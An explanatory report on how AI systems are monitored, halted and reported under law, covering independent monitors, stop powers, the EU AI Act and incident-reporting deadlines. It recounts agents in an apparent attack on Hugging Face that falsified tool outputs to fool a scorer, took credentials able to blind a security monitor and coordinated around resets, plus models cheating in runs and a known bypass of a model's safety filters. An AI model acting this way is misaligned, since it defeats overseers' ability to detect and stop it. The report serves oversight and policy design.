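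To judge any such training, an operator needs to know how often the model admits real misconduct and how often it confesses to something it did not do. Suppose a model cheats in 14.1% of 1,000 runs, the rate reported for GPT-5.4, and has been trained to admit 80% of its cheating but also falsely confesses in 5% of honest runs (the 80% and 5% are invented). The operator would receive about 113 true confessions and 43 false ones, and about 28 cases of cheating would go unreported. Those 28 are unlikely to be a random sample, because they will probably include cases in which the model misread the rules, and the operator may have misread them in the same way.

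A confession is therefore a good reason to inspect a run, but a report of no problems is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The University of York's guidance allows for self-monitoring by the AI, independent monitoring, or both. Using both lets people act on an early confession without relying on the AI to make one.

### What independence requires

If a courier company's robot and its monitor rely on the same wheel sensor, the monitor is not an independent check, even if the company bought it from another firm. The monitor needs its own source of data, such as a separate speed sensor or a camera at a busy corner.

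Software systems have the same problem, and they may also falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool outputs in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' deception was mainly aimed at the automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

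OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. An operator should find out which record its own monitor uses and whether the AI system can write to it.

Network traffic is one source of evidence that does not depend on a model's account of its own behaviour or on a readable chain of reasoning. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems during an evaluation in which AISI had deliberately given models internet access.

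Investigators need independent data too. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but OpenAI set its scope, supplied the transcripts and could redact non-public information. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Their report is still the best outside evidence on the agents' behaviour, but a second analysis using another developer's model would have been a useful check.

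An alarm also needs to go directly to someone with the power to act. In May and June the warnings at OpenAI reached staff who either did not convey how significant they were or decided to let the test continue. Under the company's new procedure, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That reverses the choice made on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Similarly, the courier company could have the monitor's vendor alert the safety manager directly, as well as the dispatcher whose deliveries a halt would delay.

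The alarm must also work when the monitor is attacked. Less than three hours after OpenAI's security tool raised the alert of 19 July, agents obtained credentials for that tool's sensors. Credentials like these might let an intruder blind a monitor. As a partial defence, the monitor can send a regular "still working" signal to a separate computer, which raises the alarm if the signal stops. One of the agents used the same method, setting up regular messages to the board so that the others could tell when its computing environment had been reset.

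The operator can also sleep through the page or choose to ignore it. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff it pages do not respond. Similarly, an unanswered alarm on a delivery robot could trigger a speed cap.

People outside the company also need a way to report problems. The Austin school district could count the Waymo cars passing its buses because it knew whose cars they were. Hugging Face could shut out its intruders but did not know whom to call. The courier company can print a phone number and an ID number on every robot and send the calls to the safety manager.

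## Who is the supervising authority?

Steiner and Unbehaun's monitor informs "a supervising authority", a phrase that covers four jobs: receiving the report, judging the evidence, ordering a halt, and allowing the system back into service. At a small company one person might do all four. At the courier company the dispatcher receives the alarm, but only a maintenance engineer can tell a worn sensor from a faulty update, and only the safety manager can withdraw the whole fleet. After an injury, a regulator may decide when the robots return to service.

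Dividing the jobs makes sense because the person who sees an alarm first is often not the person who understands it best. But it also creates more points where a report can stall, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 did when it reached the on-call staff. A company therefore needs a named person for each job and a rule for what happens when the person judging the evidence cannot decide.

### Four questions about any power to stop

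Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, asks four questions about any power to stop a machine: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. His simplest case is an escalator, where a red button stops the whole machine. Anyone may press it, seeing a person in trouble is enough evidence, and no expertise is needed.

Even then, people may not act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue does not prove that the campaign worked, but a company that gives its staff the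 power to halt a machine should also remind them of it.

AI agents make all four questions harder. To send an email, a model produces a request, and a separate program that holds the email account carries it out. Perez points out that people can therefore stop the agent by revoking the program's passwords, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. But the developer, the deployer and the company that runs the servers may each control only part of the system, and a task that one of them stops may continue elsewhere.

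The evidence is also scattered, as it was between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that even a regulator with enough experts would have difficulty telling relevant changes in an AI system from irrelevant ones. A regulator without such experts will depend heavily on the developer's account.

Perez's questions concern only the halt, so an organisation has to decide separately who should receive the report and who may allow the system to resume.

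### The dispatcher, the contractor and the manufacturer

The dispatcher can act fastest. If the company has given her a stop control, she can halt its robots without consulting a lawyer or a regulator. She cannot stop another company's robots that run the same faulty software, and she may hesitate to stop her own if a mistaken halt would count against her. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. An overseer needs to understand when action is necessary and be able to take it.

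California dealt with a similar problem after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. As Perez recounts, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. Similarly, a warehouse worker at the courier company who sees a robot swerve could recommend a halt, and the dispatcher could order it without asking a manager.

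The system must also check who is giving the order. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If anyone can fake a stop order, attackers can use one against the system. On a delivery robot, anyone could be allowed to press a physical button that only stops the wheels, while a remote command to disable the fleet should require proof of identity.

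Steiner and Unbehaun had in mind a third party under contract, which can compel only what the contract allows. If the courier company hires a monitoring firm, the contract could let the firm cap the robots' speed on its own authority and require the company to respond within ten minutes when the firm recommends a halt. It could also forbid the company from dismissing the firm for raising an alarm. Without such terms, the company can ignore the firm or replace it. Unless the manufacturer signs too, the firm has no right to the manufacturer's logs and cannot make it withdraw a bad update.

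The provider, here the manufacturer, usually has the widest technical reach. It may be able to send corrected software to every robot or cut them off from a server they depend on. It also understands the system best, but it loses money and reputation when it admits a fault. Perez examined the safety frameworks of the leading AI developers and found that they provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already running. A developer also cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

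### Sector regulators and state offices

A public regulator can compel a company to act even when the company disagrees, but the statute determines how quickly. Perez compares several statutes. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to 60 days when a lawsuit is impractical. The EU's Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents requires governments to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

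Aviation has one of the strongest regulators. After two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before investigators had established the cause. It had experts to judge the evidence and did not need a court's permission. It later decided what repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

In the United States, federal and state bodies hold different powers over cars. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over a steering-assistance feature. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and all the cars stayed on the road. Two months earlier, the California Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state could do this because Cruise needed its permission to operate. A regulator cannot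 use this power over an AI system that needs no permit.

The US Food and Drug Administration can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device, and to tell hospitals to stop using it, if the device will probably cause serious injury or death. EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to have a "kill functionality" that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. The trading firm operates this function, so the regulator depends on the firm to use it in time.

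Some regulators can also order a company to destroy an AI model. The US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. Compliance with such an order is hard to check because a company can easily copy a model. Perez notes that the Commission relied on a sworn statement from the company.

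Courts can overturn a regulator's halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued a new one with the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt of court. An AI regulator might have an easier case for halting a fleet of identical robots, because a fault in their shared software affects them all. It would still need evidence that the fault was in the software and not in one robot's sensor.

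The state offices that receive reports about advanced AI have much less power than California's vehicle regulator. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it does not let that office halt a model. Perez found that US state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but give no office the power to interrupt a running system.

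### The EU AI Act: four duties on different dates

The EU's AI Act divides the work among the provider, the deployer and a public authority. Suppose an employer uses AI software to rank job applicants, and after an update the software begins to rank women much lower than before. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so four of its provisions would matter here:

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
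|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The provider | Build in a way for the person overseeing the system to stop it safely | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Inform the provider and the market surveillance authority of a risk, and suspend use | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 20 | The provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | From 2 December 2027 |
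| Article 79 | The market surveillance authority | Investigate a risk and order correction, withdrawal or recall | Since 2 August 2026 |

Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must let the employer's overseer interrupt the software "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The employer chooses the overseer. Perez points out that the Act does not specify when or on what evidence the overseer should press the button, and that no public authority may press it.

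Article 26(5) is the closest thing to a rule on whom the employer must notify. If the employer has reason to consider that using the software as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The duty depends on that risk, whether or not the software has departed from its trained behaviour, so it would cover discrimination present from the beginning but not a new ranking of applicants that harmed nobody's rights.

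The employer can suspend only its own use, and other employers may be running the same update. Article 20 is meant to address this by placing duties on the provider. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the companies that use it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause with the employer that reported the risk, and inform the authority.

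If the provider does nothing, the authority can act under Article 79. It needs sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, and must then evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider fails to do so, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system. Perez notes that "recall" in the Act includes disabling a system already in use, so the order can cover software an employer has installed. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

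These duties were all due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

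The postponement leaves the authority with little to enforce. Article 79 already applies, but it depends on a breach of the Act, and the provider and employer do not yet have to meet the high-risk rules. The authority could still act against a practice that the Act bans. It probably could not use Article 82 before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed. Until then, an employer that discovers the problem would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law, or on its contract with the provider.

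Even after those dates, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. A private employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2028 that has no stop function under Article 14. An important dispute could arise over whether an update that alters the software's rankings counts as a significant design change.

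The courier's robot will probably fall under different rules, because the European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act's high-risk regime. They told the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's rules on system design, including the stop function. Articles 20 and 26 are not among the provisions to be carried over, so the robot's manufacturer and the courier company would have to check machinery law for their duties to correct, inform and suspend.

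### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie many products. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In his survey, Perez found no other binding provision for stopping a general-purpose model.

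The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many systems built on these models. If one corporate group makes both the model and the recruitment software, the AI Office supervises the provider. If a separate company builds the software on that group's model, a national authority supervises the provider instead. There are exceptions for sectors with their own supervisors. An employer outside the provider's group remains under national supervision in either case, so an employer that finds a departure may have to deal with one authority about its own conduct while another investigates the provider.

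The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, but it may be slow. When a national authority asks it to act on a system that only the AI Office may supervise, it has up to four months to agree or explain why it won't. By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The AI Office could help force a correction or keep a model off the market, but it is not a reliable way to halt an agent that is breaking into a computer network.

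### Which AI laws contain a power to stop?

Perez looked for stopping requirements in 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain binding ones:

| Instrument | Who can or must stop what |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The overseer can interrupt a high-risk system, the deployer must suspend its use, and public authorities can order its withdrawal |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown |
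| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to cease or correct a violation after an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and agencies can require its suspension or recall |
| China, Generative AI Interim Measures | Providers must stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |
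| China, Human-like Interactive AI Measures | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and regulators can order it stopped |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer that disables the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the EU, Vietnam and Korea's Informatization Act provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others stop a service, a flow of information or a customer's right to use the system.

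The survey shows how little AI law covers stopping, but its headline figure depends on what it counts. Thirteen of the 40 instruments are US state laws on companion chatbots. Counting them as one would reduce the total to 28 and raise the seven's share from less than a fifth to a quarter. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI. He cites a Texas law that requires a state department to suspend or restrict the authorisation of a driverless vehicle in unsafe condition, but he does not count it among the seven. A company that operates cars, aircraft or medical devices may face much stronger stopping powers than the survey suggests.

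Korea's emergency shutdown rule comes closest to giving a public authority the power to stop an AI system. The head of a central agency can require developers, providers and users to activate a system's shutdown function "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build this function, so a company that receives an order may have nothing to activate. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the government, with no dedicated staff or procedure, would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown.

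The United States has no federal equivalent. An executive order of June 2026 calls for officials to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models, but explicitly does not authorise compulsory approval. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, but it was not law by 4 October, when Perez reported that Congress had enacted no federal system for stopping AI.

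### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government nevertheless took two AI models away from all their users in June 2026. Both were versions of the same Anthropic model. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies under a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

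On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. If officials had first asked what Anthropic could switch off, they might have found a narrower measure, such as blocking certain kinds of request.

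The government cited national security and pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific security finding. The directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so Perez relies on Anthropic's statement and press reports for its contents. The concern was that users could bypass the safeguards, and none of this suggests that either model had departed from its trained behaviour.

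Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The case for acting quickly is reasonable. The filters separated the public from a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If they failed, an attacker could do lasting damage within days, whereas Anthropic could restore lost access later. The bypass was already known, but that does not help Anthropic's case much, since a known hole can still be dangerous. Its comparison with other models is more persuasive, because withdrawing Fable 5 would have made little difference if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The government has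 published nothing that would let an outsider test whether they could.

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it also acted on preliminary evidence, but only after two crashes, under a named statute and in a published order. Boeing and the airlines could see what they had to answer, while Anthropic had to respond to an order whose evidence and legal basis remained largely hidden.

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. The Commerce Department had ordered the halt, and Anthropic in practice needed the government's agreement to restore access, but no independent body is known to have judged the evidence for halting or restoring it.

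At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request, though the government had issued no order. According to Perez, the request rested on voluntary agreements between the company and the government. An informal request can be quick, but a company can refuse it, and outsiders have no order to examine or challenge.

### When the developer, the system and the harm are in different countries

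Suppose the courier company operates in Seoul and rents a route-planning agent from a developer in California. The agent runs on servers in Ireland and starts sending robots onto a motorway. A Korean agency could use the emergency shutdown power because lives are in danger. It could easily enforce an order against the courier company, but a developer with no office or assets in Korea might ignore the order. The Irish authority would probably have no power under the AI Act if the agent was neither sold nor used in the EU, since the Act does not apply merely because a server is there. California's Office of Emergency Services could not halt the agent either.

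The quickest remedy is for the courier company in Seoul to revoke the agent's access to the robots, which stops the danger there even if the agent keeps running in Ireland. It doesn't protect a courier in Tokyo that uses the same agent, so somebody still has to tell the developer.

Aviation regulators have an easier task because each can close its own airspace without waiting for the others, and an aircraft cannot carry passengers to a country that will not let it land. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the European regulator followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. An AI agent, by contrast, can act in a country over the internet even if neither the developer nor its computers are there.

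An authority can sometimes get around this by giving orders to a company that controls access for many others, such as a search engine or a cloud provider. Courts disagree about how widely such orders should apply. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove certain search results worldwide. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice declined to require Google to remove links worldwide under EU data protection law. A Korean court that ordered a cloud company to shut down an agent everywhere would face the same question.

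An order in the developer's own country can also reach too far. In June 2026, a US government decision led Anthropic to withdraw its models, and users abroad lost access whether or not their own authorities saw any danger. A hospital abroad that depended on Fable 5 could not have appealed to its national regulator to restore it. Any organisation that relies on a foreign model therefore needs a way to work without it, as well as a way to stop it.

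The courier company can settle part of this in its contract with the developer, which can name someone who answers at any hour, require the developer to warn all its customers of a dangerous fault, and confirm that the company may cut off the agent locally without permission or penalty. The company should also find out in advance which Korean agency would take its call, because they all have the power to order a shutdown.

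## What does the law require to be reported, and how soon?

Most departures do not have to be reported to a public authority, because most reporting laws are triggered by harm. A company can therefore watch a serious fault develop for weeks without having to report it to any regulator.

### When a malfunction becomes a serious incident

Suppose an emergency call centre in the EU uses AI software to rank calls by urgency, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. After an update, the software takes longer to recognise a cardiac arrest. The monitor reports a departure, but Article 3(49) of the Act makes it a serious incident only if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

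- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued for consultation in September 2025, defines a malfunction as a system's failure to deliver the performance stated in its provider's technical documentation. Its examples include unexpected behaviour and significant drops in accuracy. If the documentation states that the software will recognise 95% of cardiac arrests within 30 seconds, and an updated version recognises only 80% in that time, the system has malfunctioned. The malfunction becomes reportable when a caller suffers serious harm that a prompt ambulance would probably have prevented.

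Harm can still count as caused by an AI system when a person made a decision in between. One of the draft's examples is a doctor who misses an illness because an AI system wrongly classified the patient as low risk. But the draft leaves out harm that results from users' unexpected errors, so a provider might blame a dispatcher for trusting the ranking too much.

The draft sets a different threshold for each kind of harm. Harm to health can count as serious if it leads to a hospital stay. Property damage must leave the property unfit for its purpose, and should also exceed 5% of the purchase price. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, as when a power substation would take years to replace.

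The European Commission would require reports of fundamental rights breaches only when they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, although the Act does not use the word "serious" for these breaches. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. Under this reading, a provider would not have to report that its recruitment software unlawfully rejected one woman because of her sex. The Commission's guidance cannot change the Act, and a court could take a stricter view.

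The draft is also unclear about systems that cause harm while behaving as trained. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which might exclude recruitment software that has always discriminated. Yet one of its examples of a reportable breach is software that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and the example does not require any change in the software's behaviour. The example is probably the better guide, because the Act is meant to protect the candidates whether or not the discrimination is new.

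The draft is harder to apply to harm with several causes. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise it for assuming that a single system causes each incident. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another until prices rose, without any explicit agreement. Each algorithm could have stayed within its profile, so no provider would have had a malfunction to report.

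The draft guidance on serious incidents appears to be the latest version. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* still offered only the draft at the end of May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists guidelines on other parts of the Act from May to July, but none on serious incidents.

### Who reports under Article 73, and when?

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. If the provider does not know where that was, the draft guidance directs it to the authority of the country where the deployer has its business. Since the Omnibus, providers of systems that only the EU's AI Office may supervise report to that office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

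The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Article 73 also sets outer limits:

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days after becoming aware |
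| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

The time limit for reporting starts when somebody becomes aware of the incident, not when the monitor first detects the departure. If the call centre's monitor raises an alarm on 1 February and a patient suffers serious harm on 1 March, the month in between does not count towards the limit.

Article 73 is less clear about whose awareness starts the 15 days, because it refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". If the call centre learns of the injury on 1 March and tells the provider on 2 March, the provider's deadline could be 16 or 17 March. A careful provider would use the earlier date.

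Under the draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours, and then the authority. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A deployer such as a call centre therefore needs to know how to file a report itself, including at weekends.

The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later. This matters most when it has only two days to report, because nobody may yet know whether the damage to a power network is irreversible. The draft tells the provider to file an initial report even then.

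After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But before it tells the authority, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, changes to log files and switching off monitoring tools as possible alterations. The call centre's provider will want to reverse the faulty update at once. The fastest way to do so is to notify the authority that day and save a copy of the faulty version and its logs. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

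Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties have little practical effect so far. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed. Providers of systems like the call centre's will therefore probably have no enforceable duty to report until 2 December 2027.

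Several sectors will still largely follow other rules after that. Providers of AI in medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because medical device law already covers injuries. The draft treats operators of energy and water systems in much the same way, since EU laws on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure already require them to report disruptions. Article 73 does not apply to AI built into motor vehicles and aircraft.

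### Faster deadlines for general-purpose models

A separate duty already applies to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires these developers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the duties began in August 2025 and that the Commission could enforce them a year later.

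The Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has the same limits of 2 days for harm to infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious harm. It adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is injured. These include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

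The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, what the developer has done, and what it wants the authorities to do. A root cause analysis can follow. If the developer lacks any of this information, it says so in the report. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps the records for at least five years.

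For example, on 20 July 2026 OpenAI's responders connected the company's agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a first report under the five-day limit would have been due by 25 July. If OpenAI had filed it that day and the incident had remained unresolved, an update would have been due by 22 August.

The attack began on 11 July, but the Code's reporting period starts only when the developer knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report than one that recognises its own agents at once. The AI Office could partly correct for this by asking when the developer received its first warning, as well as when it understood what the warning meant.

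*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the attack.

The legal basis for a second report by OpenAI is less clear. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, but did not name the provision under which OpenAI had reported. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the event does not obviously meet the definition in Article 3(49). Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the wiki was dormant.

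OpenAI may have regarded the takeover as a cyberattack under the Code, which is broader than Article 3(49) on this point, or it may simply have been cautious. As Hennis notes, the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers therefore have one less reason to argue that a doubtful case falls below the threshold.

### California and New York

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed reporting laws for developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027.

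*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the two laws and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories, three of which require actual harm. One of those three covers the theft of a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under that category until someone was injured or killed. The EU's Code would give the developer five days to report it.

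The fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena applied this category to the Hugging Face attack in July and found it unclear whether the attack qualified. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but they may have deceived OpenAI or may just have used every means available. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest element to show, because the attack injured nobody and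 caused limited financial loss.

Investigators from METR and Redwood later found falsified tool outputs, which make it easier to argue that the attack involved deception, even though the agents mainly aimed to deceive the automated scorer. These outputs do not settle whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to investigate to decide whether it owed a report, although the purpose of the report is to alert the government to something that needs investigating.

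California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California's report only has to include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report with only these details would be quick to write, but an official would not learn from it how the agents escaped or whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

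### Cars and medical devices

US regulators of cars and medical devices have used incident reports for much longer, and their rules give a clearer picture of the choices.

An NHTSA order first issued in 2021 requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes involving driverless cars. Under the version in force since June 2025, they have five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, provided the automated driving system was engaged at the time or within the 30 seconds before. They report lesser crashes monthly if the expected damage exceeds $1,000. The company does not have to decide whether the software was at fault, so the trigger is much easier to apply than California's test for deception, and NHTSA can look for patterns that a single company might dismiss.

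The order covers only crashes, but a separate rule covers defects. A manufacturer must tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that its vehicles have a safety-related defect. Waymo's recall over school buses fell under this rule, which applies even if nobody has been hurt. The rule's weakness is that the manufacturer decides whether a defect exists and can take a long time to do so.

The medical device rules come closest to covering near misses. A manufacturer must report a malfunction to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. It must therefore report a heart monitor that raises its alarm two minutes late, even if a nurse had already noticed the patient's condition. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial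 harm to public health. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, within ten working days. The EU's medical device law also covers events that might have led to serious harm.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to a listed harm | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
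| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk leads to a listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to another authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
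| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US driverless cars, NHTSA order | A crash involving automated driving | NHTSA | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | About $28,000 a day, up to about $139 million |
| US medical devices, FDA rules | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurs | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation |

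The deadlines are hard to compare because they start at different points. New York's 72 hours is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it starts only once the developer has determined that the event qualifies. A developer that spends three weeks deciding could still report on time.

### The same fault with three outcomes

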